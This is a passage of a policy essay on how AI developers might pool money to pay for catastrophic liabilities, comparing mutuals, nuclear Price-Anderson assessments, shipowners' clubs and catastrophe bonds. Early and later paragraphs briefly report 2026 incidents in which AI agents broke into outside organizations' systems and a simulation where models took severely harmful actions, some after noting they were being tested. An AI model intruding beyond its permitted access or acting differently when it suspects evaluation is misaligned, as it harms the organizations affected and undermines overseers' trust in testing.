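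The organizations whose systems the models entered suffered the first losses. In the worst of Anthropic's original three cases, its model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic's July report mentions offers to help with repairs but no compensation. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, calls the reported data loss in OpenAI's case "fairly benign" but notes that a model could have reached more sensitive targets.

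OpenAI also faces legal costs. A nonprofit sued in September over the Hugging Face breach, asking the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the suit meritless. California sued in November, and OpenAI complained that the state appeared to be singling it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

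These incidents show that one supplier's error can affect at least three likely members of a developers' fund within a few months. But they don't establish that catastrophic losses would be equally correlated, because the known damage was small and Anthropic had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its released models.

### A change in the law

A court ruling can make several developers owe money without any new accident. Suppose customers have sued five developers over unrelated harms, and all five cases depend on whether a developer is responsible for what its agent decides to do. If an appeals court rules that developers are responsible, all five claims become much more valuable on the same day.

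Trout and colleagues report that parts of the American liability insurance market nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because courts had changed the law in ways insurers didn't predict. A new statute usually applies to future conduct, so a fund can raise premiums before claims arrive. But a court ruling on existing law can apply to what developers did years ago, when the fund was charging premiums based on a narrower view of their liability.

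California has removed one possible defense for the whole industry. Since January 1, 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. The broader question of liability for AI agents remains unsettled, and Anthropic has also warned about it, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

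Broader AI liability in the United States would affect all the American members of a fund together, and pressure for it is growing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that leading AI companies should not get exemptions (Uren, 2026, *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*). A bipartisan group of senators wants both makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, is also gaining support (Kahn, 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*).

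Developers' public statements could be another shared source of liability. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect plaintiffs to use AI executives' warnings about danger as evidence that harm was foreseeable. If that argument succeeded against one developer, lawyers would try it against the others. Developers could respond that they gave warnings and took precautions, which might count in their favor. VandeHei and Allen also note that courts have begun treating chatbots as products, which probably puts chatbots outside the federal law that protects websites from liability for users' posts.

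Trout and colleagues argue that clear safety standards would reduce this risk by giving courts a fixed idea of what reasonable care requires. A developer that met the standard would have a defense, and insurers could better predict how courts would treat developers that didn't.

### Many agents interacting

Agents built on different companies' models increasingly interact with one another. They can fail to coordinate, work against each other or cooperate against the people they are supposed to serve. Trout and colleagues compare the possible results to bank runs and to stock market crashes in which trading programs react to each other's sales.

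Suppose AI purchasing agents from three developers react to one another's orders and create a severe shortage of a medical product. Each agent might have behaved sensibly given what the others did, so victims could sue all three developers. The developers could then owe money at the same time, even if testing each model alone could not have revealed a flaw. Using different models wouldn't necessarily help, because the harm comes from how the agents interact.

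The evidence is mostly experimental. In one study that Trout and colleagues describe, two agents each recognized the same scam, but then reassured each other instead of checking and became overconfident about their system's safety. Such failures had not caused catastrophic losses by mid-2026. Trout and colleagues think no more than fifty people in the world study these failures full time, so the lack of known disasters is only weak evidence that the risk is small.

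### How quickly the odds change

Saskatchewan's crop insurer can use past harvests to set premiums because the chance of drought changes slowly, but AI developers' risks change much faster. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year.

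More capable AI doesn't necessarily cause more accidents per use. Trout and colleagues compared an index of reported misuse and harmful output with an index of AI use. Each year from 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled and use grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the two years. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of incident.

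But a fund's losses depend on the total number of incidents, which quadrupled by these figures. If the average cost of an incident stayed the same, losses would double every year. A fund that set its premiums at the average of the past three years' losses would collect only 29 percent of what it needed for the next year. The shortfall would be larger if incidents also became more expensive, and Trout and colleagues think the worst ones are becoming more severe. Their examples range from an airline chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death suits by 2025.

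A new model can also change the odds of harm within months. When Anthropic simulated part of one of its 2026 incidents, the model from the original incident took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation. Its ordinary pre-release tests had also not revealed misbehavior as serious as that in the real incidents.

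One developer's new model can raise the risk for its rivals. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in all major operating systems and browsers. The company initially restricted access so that others could fix their software. If a model like that became widely available before the flaws were fixed, attackers could use it against the systems of every member of the fund, including members that had changed nothing themselves.

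Insurers have priced a new technology with little data before. Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s, nuclear insurers were estimating about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which later evidence showed to be the right order of magnitude. A government report from the time estimated one per 20,000 years. The insurers employed engineers and inspected power plants. An AI fund could similarly test models before setting premiums.

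That precedent makes me more optimistic about pricing than about saving. Frequent testing might let a fund charge roughly the right premium for this year's models. But when the risk keeps rising, as in the earlier example where the chance of loss doubled every three years, even correct premiums from the early years add little to the reserve. And an estimate of the right order of magnitude can still be several times too low, which would matter a lot to a fund with five members.

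Fast change does help when a flaw is in a model, since a model that developers replace within months has less time to cause losses several years in a row. But Irregular's mistake was in the testing environment, and it lasted through several generations of Anthropic's models.

### When every member has less money

The year after Saskatchewan's drought, higher crop prices led farmers to buy more cover, so their premiums rose when the fund needed rebuilding. An AI catastrophe could instead reduce the income of every developer, including those that had nothing to do with it.

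Trout and colleagues describe several ways AI developers could all lose money at the same time. Businesses could stop adopting AI, governments could restrict it, and investors could suddenly withdraw. Insurers might also stop covering AI, as they did with terrorism after the September 11 attacks, when the loss of cover froze construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in. In their worst-case scenario, which is not a forecast, a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage reduces American economic output by several trillion dollars over five years. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the mechanism is plausible.

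Governments have already acted against more than one developer at a time. By July 2026, according to Trout and colleagues, national security concerns had contributed to bans or delays in the release of powerful models. American officials doubted that OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards were strong enough. A serious accident could lead to much longer restrictions.

This would be especially damaging to a fund that relied on retrospective assessments. Suppose five developers each promise to pay up to $2 billion after a catastrophe, and one of them causes a $10 billion loss and goes bankrupt. The other four still owe $8 billion. If investors then withdraw and each of the four can pay only half its share, victims receive $4 billion. The fund can therefore fall short even if developers' losses are uncorrelated, because one accident can reduce every developer's ability to pay.

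An AI catastrophe would hurt some members more than others. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on AI. The companies with the most income from other businesses might therefore be best able to pay afterwards. They would also need the fund least, and might leave before the next premium was due.

Money that members had already paid in would be safer, provided the fund had kept it out of AI companies' shares. A fund holding $3 billion in government bonds would still have $3 billion after the industry's value collapsed.

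## Funds paid for by the developers themselves

Money that AI developers have already set aside would be more reliable in an industry-wide crisis than their promises to pay later, but promises can cover a loss in the first year, before much has been saved. Proposals for a developers' fund differ in how much they rely on savings or promises, and in whether the company that caused the loss pays more than the others.

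### Five developers and a $10 billion loss

Suppose five developers of equal size want to cover losses of up to $10 billion, and one of them causes a loss of that size.

If five developers each pay in $200 million a year, the fund takes ten years to reach its full $10 billion, ignoring interest. If the loss it is meant to cover has a one-in-fifty chance of happening each year, there is a 17 percent chance that it happens before the fund can pay for it in full.

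If the developers pay after a loss occurs, a loss in year one is no harder to cover than a loss in year ten. A $10 billion loss split equally among five developers costs each of them $2 billion. But if the developer that caused the loss is bankrupt and can pay nothing, the other four owe $2.5 billion each.

They could also make the responsible developer pay as much as it can before anyone else contributes. If it can pay $6 billion, the other four owe $1 billion each. Or they could combine saving with assessments. After four years they would have $4 billion in the fund, and an assessment of $1.2 billion each would cover the rest.

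| Design | When members pay | Who pays for one developer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prefunded industry pool | Every year, before a loss | All members |
| Mutual | Premiums before a loss, and possibly more afterwards | All members, up to the limit of the responsible developer's policy |
| Retrospective assessment | After a loss | All members, including the responsible developer |
| Shared residual liability | After a loss that the responsible developer cannot fully pay | The responsible developer first, then the others |
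| Shipowners' club | At the start of each year, with extra payments after a bad one | All members |

Paying after a loss costs each developer an average of $40 million a year, the same as a fair premium, and lets the developer invest the money in the meantime.

### A pool for ordinary losses

Stetler's industry pool, which would cover recurring losses that fall between private insurance and federal reinsurance, is the easiest of these funds to run on yearly premiums. Like a crop insurer that never has a severe drought, it would have good and bad years but no catastrophic ones. Suppose the five developers' ordinary claims total between $300 million and $700 million a year and average $500 million. If each developer pays in $100 million a year, a reserve of a few hundred million dollars would cover the shortfall in most bad years.

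In the law journal version of the proposal, Stetler argues that regulation, lawsuits and voluntary guidelines cannot cope with rare catastrophes with widespread effects. A shared financial system would spread the cost, reward careful developers and reveal new threats earlier. Stetler also wants to turn safety practices into standards that developers must meet to qualify for cover. Besides crop insurance, the precedents include nuclear power, terrorism, floods and medical malpractice.

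Large developers hardly need help with ordinary losses, because a company that can afford a $100 million premium can probably pay a $100 million claim. The federal government would cover a loss that might bankrupt the company, much as it covers the worst crop losses. Stetler's pool might still be useful, because a shared record of small claims could reveal weaknesses before they cause a disaster. But the pool would mostly leave open whether good years can pay for catastrophic ones.

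The developers could also use the same pool to save for a catastrophe, but they would then have to agree on who owns the savings. After nine years, the five founders in the example have each paid in $1.8 billion. If a sixth developer joins for $200 million and has a disaster the next day, it can draw on $9 billion of other companies' money. It could instead buy an equal share for $1.5 billion, which would return $300 million to each founder, but a new company may not have that much to spare. The rules for leaving are just as awkward, because letting a departing founder take its money would shrink the fund, but developers may be reluctant to join if they can't take their money out.

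### A mutual for AI developers

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues for a nonprofit mutual partly because AI companies can't buy enough cover elsewhere. Trout says insurers are already balking at multibillion-dollar lawsuits against OpenAI and Anthropic over harms much smaller than a catastrophe.

Trout's earlier article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives a rough estimate based on conversations with insurers. A few might offer each developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit. The market would probably fail for limits much above $500 million. Trout wants the government to require the leading developers to carry about $2 billion or more. These policies could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, chemical or biological weapons, or failures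 caused by large numbers of AI agents.

The requirement would also stop developers from using a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives. If a captive satisfied the law, the richest developers could comply without sharing any risk, and smaller ones would have nobody to pool with. Trout's 2024 paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that compulsory cover keeps premiums down by preventing adverse selection, in which mainly the riskiest companies buy insurance.

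By 2026 Trout was suggesting that the government start more gently, by signalling that it did not object to a mutual. If the industry failed to form one, the government could make cover compulsory and push commercial insurers to sell it together through a joint underwriting company. Premiums would then be higher than in a mutual, which has no outside shareholders and returns surpluses to its members. American law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules but does not allow boycotts, so the mutual could not turn away a developer just because the others disliked it.

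Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani co-founded. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that the company develops the standards, audits and risk models that insurers need to price AI risks. The company would probably gain business if developers had to insure themselves. Trout finished the research for the 2025 article before joining the company, which did not fund it.

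Trout admits that pooling is not very effective for rare and severe risks, which is the main weakness of the mutual as a way to pay for catastrophes. Trout supports it largely because an insurer with a lot of money at stake has a strong reason to prevent losses. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) likewise emphasizes enforcing standards, reviewing incidents and sharing safety research. Incident reviews matter because most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, so experts may never establish what went wrong. These are good reasons to want a mutual, but they don't make its reserve grow faster.

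By the figures in Trout's proposal, the mutual would grow slowly. A $2 billion policy priced at 10 percent of its limit costs $200 million a year, the same amount each developer saves in the example. After one year without claims, the mutual has $1 billion. If one member then claims the full $2 billion, the mutual is $1 billion short.

The limit also applies to each policy separately. Five policies of $2 billion add up to $10 billion of cover, but a developer that causes a $10 billion loss can claim only $2 billion. If the developers raised every limit to $10 billion, their mutual would have promised up to $50 billion. It could cap its total payouts for any one year at $10 billion, provided members accepted less when several had claims at once.

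Nuclear power offers a partial precedent for a mutual. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which belongs to nuclear operators, covers damage to their own sites. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began requiring operators to carry this insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site, so that they could afford to clean up after an accident, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A separate system covers harm to the public. The mutual is evidence that companies in a dangerous industry can insure one another's property, but a developers' fund would mostly have to pay third parties.

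### How nuclear operators pay for harm to the public

In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress created the system for public claims after nuclear accidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that reactor owners must take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, waive most of their legal defenses. All ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so nearly every claim goes through this system.

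| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of 95 reactors, up to about $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of commercial insurers and reinsurers, charged an average annual premium of $1.1 million in 2025 for $500 million of cover at a site with one reactor. At that rate, recovering one full payout would take about 450 years of premiums. Insurers might charge an AI developer 6 to 10 percent of the cover each year, which would recover a full payout in 10 to 17 years and cost roughly 27 to 45 times as much per dollar of cover. Nuclear insurers have decades of reactor operating experience to draw on, so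 the gap probably reflects uncertainty about AI as well as expected losses.

The retrospective premiums begin when damage exceeds $500 million. Suppose an accident causes $3 billion of damage. Private insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors pay the other $2.5 billion in equal shares of about $26 million per reactor, including the reactor that had the accident.

Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year. In the $3 billion accident, payment would finish in the second year. If every owner owed the full $158 million per reactor, payment would take more than six years. The Congressional Research Service notes that the annual limit protects owners from a sudden bill but could slow compensation. The owners could borrow to pay victims sooner. At 5 percent interest, with installments at the end of each year, $15 billion of future payments would support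 a loan of about $12.6 billion.

The system has paid very little. After Three Mile Island, private insurers had $140 million available. According to the NRC, they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, including living expenses for evacuated families and lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. Cover was available by the time the governor recommended evacuating nearby pregnant women and families with young children. Some families later returned money they had not used. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

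No American accident has cost the public more than the private insurance could pay, so reactor owners have never had to pay a retrospective premium. Three Mile Island is good evidence that insurers can deliver emergency money quickly. The law clearly requires dozens of reactor owners to pay billions of dollars for someone else's accident if the insurance runs out, but Three Mile Island didn't test whether they would.

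To raise the same $15 billion from five AI developers, a fund would have to charge each of them $3 billion, 19 times the maximum for a reactor. The largest technology companies could afford this more easily than a small utility could, but if one developer failed to pay, the other four would each owe another $750 million.

AI developers could also leave a pool more easily than nuclear operators can. A nuclear operator needs a federal license and can't move its plant. The nuclear pool includes one reactor that no longer operates, Unit 1 at San Onofre in California. The United States has no such license for AI developers. A developer could stop releasing advanced models, or sell them to another company, just before an assessment came due. To address this, a fund could make members liable for everything that happened while they belonged to it and require them to deposit collateral. But as members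 deposit more collateral, retrospective assessment becomes more like saving in advance.

A fund also needs a rule for what counts as one member. Under the Price-Anderson Act, six small reactors of 120 megawatts at one plant would count as a single reactor, with a maximum assessment of $165.9 million including the surcharge. If they counted separately, the owner would owe up to $995.6 million. Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts owe no retrospective premiums for them. A fund for AI developers would have to choose whether to charge by company, by model or by some measure of size, and a rule that exempted small models might miss one that later proved dangerous.

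### When the responsible developer cannot pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the company that caused a catastrophe pay first and that the other leading developers cover whatever it could not. Friedman models this on the state guaranty system for insurance, in which surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's claims.

Friedman mainly argues that no AI company could pay for a large enough disaster, so none has to worry about damage beyond the point where it goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the rest. Shared liability would get victims more money and give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. Each company's share would depend on a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

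Companies could then form a mutual to insure themselves against this new liability, as many of the largest American law firms have done for malpractice claims. The mutual might collect money in advance, and the law might require members to pay more after a loss if the savings ran out. That combination would cover an early loss better than a mutual alone.

Friedman also considers whether the company responsible for the damage should have to go bankrupt before the others pay. Letting it fail could interrupt important safety work or let a less careful competitor acquire its staff and technology. Instead, the others could start paying once the damage reaches a fixed amount, or a government agency could decide when they should pay. Their payments could also be loans. In the five-developer example, if the responsible company could pay $6 billion itself, it would owe the other four $4 billion. Without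 interest, it could repay them over 20 years at $200 million a year.

A developer repays a loan of this kind from its own good years after the loss, so it starts in debt, like the drought pool whose drought comes first. To repay the loan, it has to survive and keep earning money, which may be unlikely after a catastrophe large enough to require one.

The most serious problem is that the other developers could also fail. Friedman's outline sets no upper limit on what they would owe. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion of damage, and Friedman suggests that an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure could be worse. If a developer caused $125 billion of damage and could pay only $6 billion, the other four would owe nearly $30 billion each. If one of them then went bankrupt without paying, the remaining three would owe nearly $40 billion each. A limit would prevent this chain of failures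 but would leave more of the damage unpaid.

### The shipowners' version

Shipowners' protection and indemnity clubs have pooled their members' liabilities to others for 170 years and now cover more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. A club charges owners at the start of the year and can demand an extra payment, known as a supplementary call, if claims are higher than expected. The clubs thus combine saving in advance with charging members after losses. Owners who leave usually have to settle their share of possible future calls, which discourages them from leaving to avoid payment.

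The 2026 plan for AI risk pools modeled on these clubs differs from the other proposals in its members. It would create separate pools for financial services, healthcare and human resources, and require both the companies that sell AI and those that use it to contribute. The main argument for it is that the clubs have long covered liabilities that other insurers would not.

A pool like this can have hundreds of members, which helps when a flaw affects only some of them. Suppose a healthcare pool has 300 members, 100 of whom use the same model. A flaw in the model costs each of those members $10 million, for a total of $1 billion. An equal assessment charges every member about $3.3 million, so the affected members recover about $6.7 million each from the rest of the pool.

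But ships rarely all run aground for the same reason, whereas a flaw in one popular AI model could lead to claims from hospitals, banks and recruiters on the same day. Giving each industry its own pool wouldn't separate the risk, and would prevent an industry with few losses from helping one with many. The pools might also sue the developer to recover what they had paid. If they won, the loss would become a single large claim on whatever fund the developers had.

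### Which losses a fund can spread

How much the five developers can help one another depends on how many of them have losses. The table assumes that each affected developer loses $10 billion, that the fund has no limit, and that all five can pay an equal share of the total.

| Developers with a $10 billion loss | Each developer's payment | Help for each affected developer, after its own payment |
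|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| 2 | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| 3 | $6 billion | $4 billion |
| 4 | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| 5 | $10 billion | None |

If k of n developers each lose L, then

help for each affected developer = L × (1 − k/n).

When all five developers have the same loss, each pays $10 billion into the fund and receives $10 billion back, so each in effect pays for its own loss.

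A fund can therefore spread the cost of one developer's failure, and it can help somewhat when a shared cause affects two or three developers. Suppose the testing mistake behind the 2026 incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google had cost each of them $10 billion. In a five-developer fund that split losses equally, the two unaffected members would have paid $6 billion each. If an attack broke every developer's safeguards and cost them all the same amount, the fund would not reduce any developer's loss.

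Few shared incidents would cost every developer the same amount. Suppose a flaw in all five companies' models costs the most widely used company $30 billion and the others $5 billion each. If the fund covered these losses by assessing each company the average, $10 billion, the most widely used company would receive $20 billion more than it paid, and each of the others would pay $5 billion more than it received. An assessment can spread the differences between members' losses, but it can't reduce the average loss.

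Shared residual liability would help even less in an industry-wide disaster. If all five developers had $10 billion losses and could pay only $6 billion each, no solvent developer would be left to cover the remaining $20 billion.

Savings would still help. After ten years without a loss, the prefunded pool would hold $10 billion and could give each developer $2 billion. Each would have paid in the same amount, so no money would have moved between members, and a developer could have saved as much alone. The pool's advantage would be discipline, because a company that can reach its own savings may spend them during a difficult year or in a race to build a better model.

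### What starts a payment and where it stops

A fund has to define which events entitle a member or victim to money. Friedman's summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists this and who must belong as further design questions. The definition is easier for nuclear power, where the fund pays for harm from radioactive material. If someone uses an AI model to help plan an attack on a power grid, a court might have to decide how much of the damage was due to the model, how much to the attacker and how much to the utility's poor security.

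A court ruling could take years, and the fund would pay nothing if the court found no developer liable. Friedman acknowledges that shared liability has little effect if the underlying law rarely holds developers responsible. Trout would apply strict liability to catastrophes, as the law already does to some especially dangerous activities.

A fund could instead pay as soon as estimated damage reached a certain level, as African Risk Capacity does for drought. Victims would get money sooner, but a poor estimate could leave them with none, as happened at first in Malawi. The response to Three Mile Island suggests a reasonable compromise, in which the fund pays emergency expenses immediately and larger claims only after someone has established responsibility.

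The definition of a single incident can matter as much as the amount of cover. Suppose three of the five developers each lose $10 billion because of a shared flaw, and members have agreed to pay up to $2 billion each per incident. If the losses count as one incident, the fund raises $10 billion, about $3.3 billion for each affected developer. If they count as three, it raises $30 billion, enough to pay all three in full, but the two unaffected members owe $6 billion each instead of $2 billion. Affected and unaffected members would both have good reason to go to court over the definition, so the developers should agree on it before they know who will benefit.

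The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Price-Anderson Act's liability limit would rise to $47.8 billion for a similar American accident, because reactor owners would pay a separate assessment for each of the three reactors. That would leave more than $42 billion unpaid. The act lets Congress decide whether to provide more, without specifying where the money would come from.

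Critics of the act say the limit subsidizes nuclear power by sparing owners the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that without it victims might wait longer for compensation or receive less. The same disagreement would arise over AI if the law ended developers' liability at the fund's limit. The developers could instead limit only the fund, so victims could still claim the rest from the company responsible. That would be fairer to victims, although a bankrupt company might have little left to pay them.

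A $10 billion fund could cover the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which Trout puts at roughly $10 billion. But it would cover only about 8 percent of the damage from a disaster the size of Hurricane Katrina, and less than a tenth of 1 percent of the estimated $16 trillion cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Even if the five developers each saved $2 billion a year instead of $200 million, they would need more than twelve years to save enough for a Katrina-sized disaster.

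## Money from outside the pool

Developers that can't save fast enough for a catastrophe could pay someone else to bear the risk, but insurers have sold them little cover so far. According to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had as much as $300 million of insurance against emerging AI risks, although accounts of the figure differed. Trout similarly estimates that insurers might offer each developer a few hundred million dollars of cover. Insurance of $300 million would pay 3 percent of a $10 billion loss.

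### What insurers sell now

Businesses that use AI can buy even less cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Gregory Allen's paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that specialist AI policies stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer. More than 60 general insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, and regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April 2026. The broadest exclusion, from W.R. Berkley, rules out any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because someone accused it of using AI.

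Insurers with permission to exclude AI losses may not use it. AIG, for instance, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use it. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND spent much of 2026 reading insurers' filings for their study, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September. They found that some insurers exclude AI losses and some cover them, but the largest group's policies don't mention AI at all (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). They inferred the size of this group by elimination. They also had no data on how many insurers had adopted the standard exclusions that became available in January 2026, so the retreat that CSIS describes may be smaller than the approvals suggest, at least until more policies come up for renewal.

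A silent policy may still pay for harm an AI system causes. If a hospital's ordinary liability insurer compensates the injured patients, it may then try to recover the money from the developer. Silent cover could therefore get money to victims sooner without reducing what a developers' fund eventually owes.

The records that Romanosky and Robinson examined also show why insurers struggle to price a catastrophe. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI, 150 concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Of 713 public incidents, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. An insurer could study all these cases and still learn little about the chance that an AI-assisted attack shuts down a power grid. Even the known losses vary widely, with CSIS's examples ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over its chatbot's false statement to Anthropic's $1.5 billion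 copyright settlement.

Developers use contracts to avoid some losses. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at what that customer paid in the previous twelve months. But a contract can't bind people who never signed it, such as the residents of a city that loses power, and a catastrophe fund would exist mainly to pay their claims.

The AI developer Anthropic warned prospective investors about the gap in cover in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, before selling shares to the public. The company said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also warned that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the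 capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It thinks insurers may lack the expertise as well (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

Companies selling shares have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one that they left out. The warning therefore doesn't measure how much cover exists. Still, Anthropic has already had one loss that was too big for its policies. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for the company's copyright settlement. It also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. A fund that took on those promises would need to set its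 own limit.

Some experts expect the gap to close. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, cited by CSIS, argue that worries about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated because a dedicated market will develop, as one did for cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues think policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the whole industry coordinates. But the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and a $2 billion policy would cover only a fifth of a $10 billion loss.

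### Three ways to fill a shortfall

In the earlier example, five developers have a one-in-fifty-year loss in year three. If that loss is $10 billion, their fair premiums of $200 million a year will have put $600 million in the fund, so somebody else has to provide the other $9.4 billion.

If the government provides the remaining $9.4 billion and never asks for it back, the money is a subsidy. Victims receive their compensation, but the developers have paid only 6 percent of it, so the fund has not financed itself. The government's promise to provide the money also benefits developers in years without a catastrophe. If the chance of having to pay is one in fifty each year, the free promise is worth about $190 million a year to them.

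If the government lends the money, or pays under a backstop and recovers the payment from later premiums, the fund still finances itself as long as its members survive and keep paying. An interest-free loan, like the one African Risk Capacity received, would be partly a subsidy.

Investors can also put up the money in return for a yearly payment that starts before any loss. They lose their capital if the catastrophe happens. Although this money comes from outside the fund, the members have paid for the protection, as they would with reinsurance. At 6 percent of the cover, the low end of the prices that insurers mentioned to Trout, $10 billion of protection would cost $600 million a year. Over fifty years the developers would pay $30 billion for protection against, on average, one $10 billion loss.

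| Source of the missing money | Developers' payments before the loss | Developers' payments for it afterwards | Who finally bears the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | $200 million a year | None | Taxpayers |
| Loan at 3 percent interest | $200 million a year | About $630 million a year for 20 years | Developers |
| Investors' capital | At least $600 million a year | None | Investors, in return for the yearly payments |

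The last row is optimistic, since Trout's price was for much smaller policies.

OpenAI and Anthropic have considered a simpler option, settling lawsuits with money that investors gave them to build their businesses. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) explains that AI companies are facing large lawsuits before they have profits to pay for them. Using investors' money may work for a copyright case, but after a catastrophe the company would be spending its shareholders' money just when they were least willing to provide more.

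### How a catastrophe bond would work

A catastrophe bond raises capital from investors who don't need to own any part of an AI company. Insurers mostly use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developers' fund that wanted $1 billion of cover for three years could use one as follows.

1. The fund sets up a separate company whose only job is to issue the bond.
2. Investors pay that company $1 billion, which it keeps in safe assets such as short-term government debt.
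3. The fund pays the company a premium, say $60 million a year. The company passes it on to investors together with the interest on the safe assets. If those assets earn 4 percent, investors receive 10 percent a year.
4. If the catastrophe named in the contract happens, the company gives the fund some or all of the $1 billion, and investors lose that amount.
5. If three years pass without one, investors get their $1 billion back.

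If the chance of catastrophe is one in fifty each year, investors face about a 6 percent chance of losing their money over the three years. The fund would pay three times the expected loss, but it would have a full $1 billion of protection from the first day. The cash would already be in an account, so the fund wouldn't have to collect an assessment from a struggling developer.

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a storm in Florida has little effect on the rest of their savings. An AI catastrophe might well also bring down technology shares, so the bond would lose money when investors could least afford it, and they would probably demand a higher return for that risk. The bond also lasts only three years. If AI became more dangerous in the meantime, the fund would have to pay more for the next bond, and it would have built up no savings while paying for the first.

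The contract has to define the trigger, the event that entitles the fund to the money. One option is to reimburse the fund for what it has paid victims. This closely matches the fund's needs, but lawsuits can last for years, and investors would have to trust the fund to resist weak claims. The fund could instead receive the money once an independent estimate of the damage from AI passed $10 billion, but EconoFact points out that it can be hard to prove whether AI had any role in a cyberattack.

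A trigger based on an observable event would be quicker to apply. But if the bond had paid whenever an AI model entered an outside company's computers without permission, the security tests of 2026 would have triggered it several times, even though the known damage was small. Investors would have lost $1 billion, and the fund would have had no large claims to spend it on. A narrower trigger, such as the theft of a model from its developer, could leave the fund with nothing after a catastrophe that began in some other way. Malawi had this problem when its drought index failed to register a drought.

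Vague wording can do as much harm as a bad index. The drug company Merck fought its insurers over about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack because they invoked an exclusion for acts of war. They settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. CSIS recommends that a law creating a government backstop specify in advance what kind of model failure counts, how much total damage it must cause, and which official certifies it. A bond would need much the same definitions, and a certifier that both the fund and the investors trusted.

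### How the terrorism backstop gets its money back

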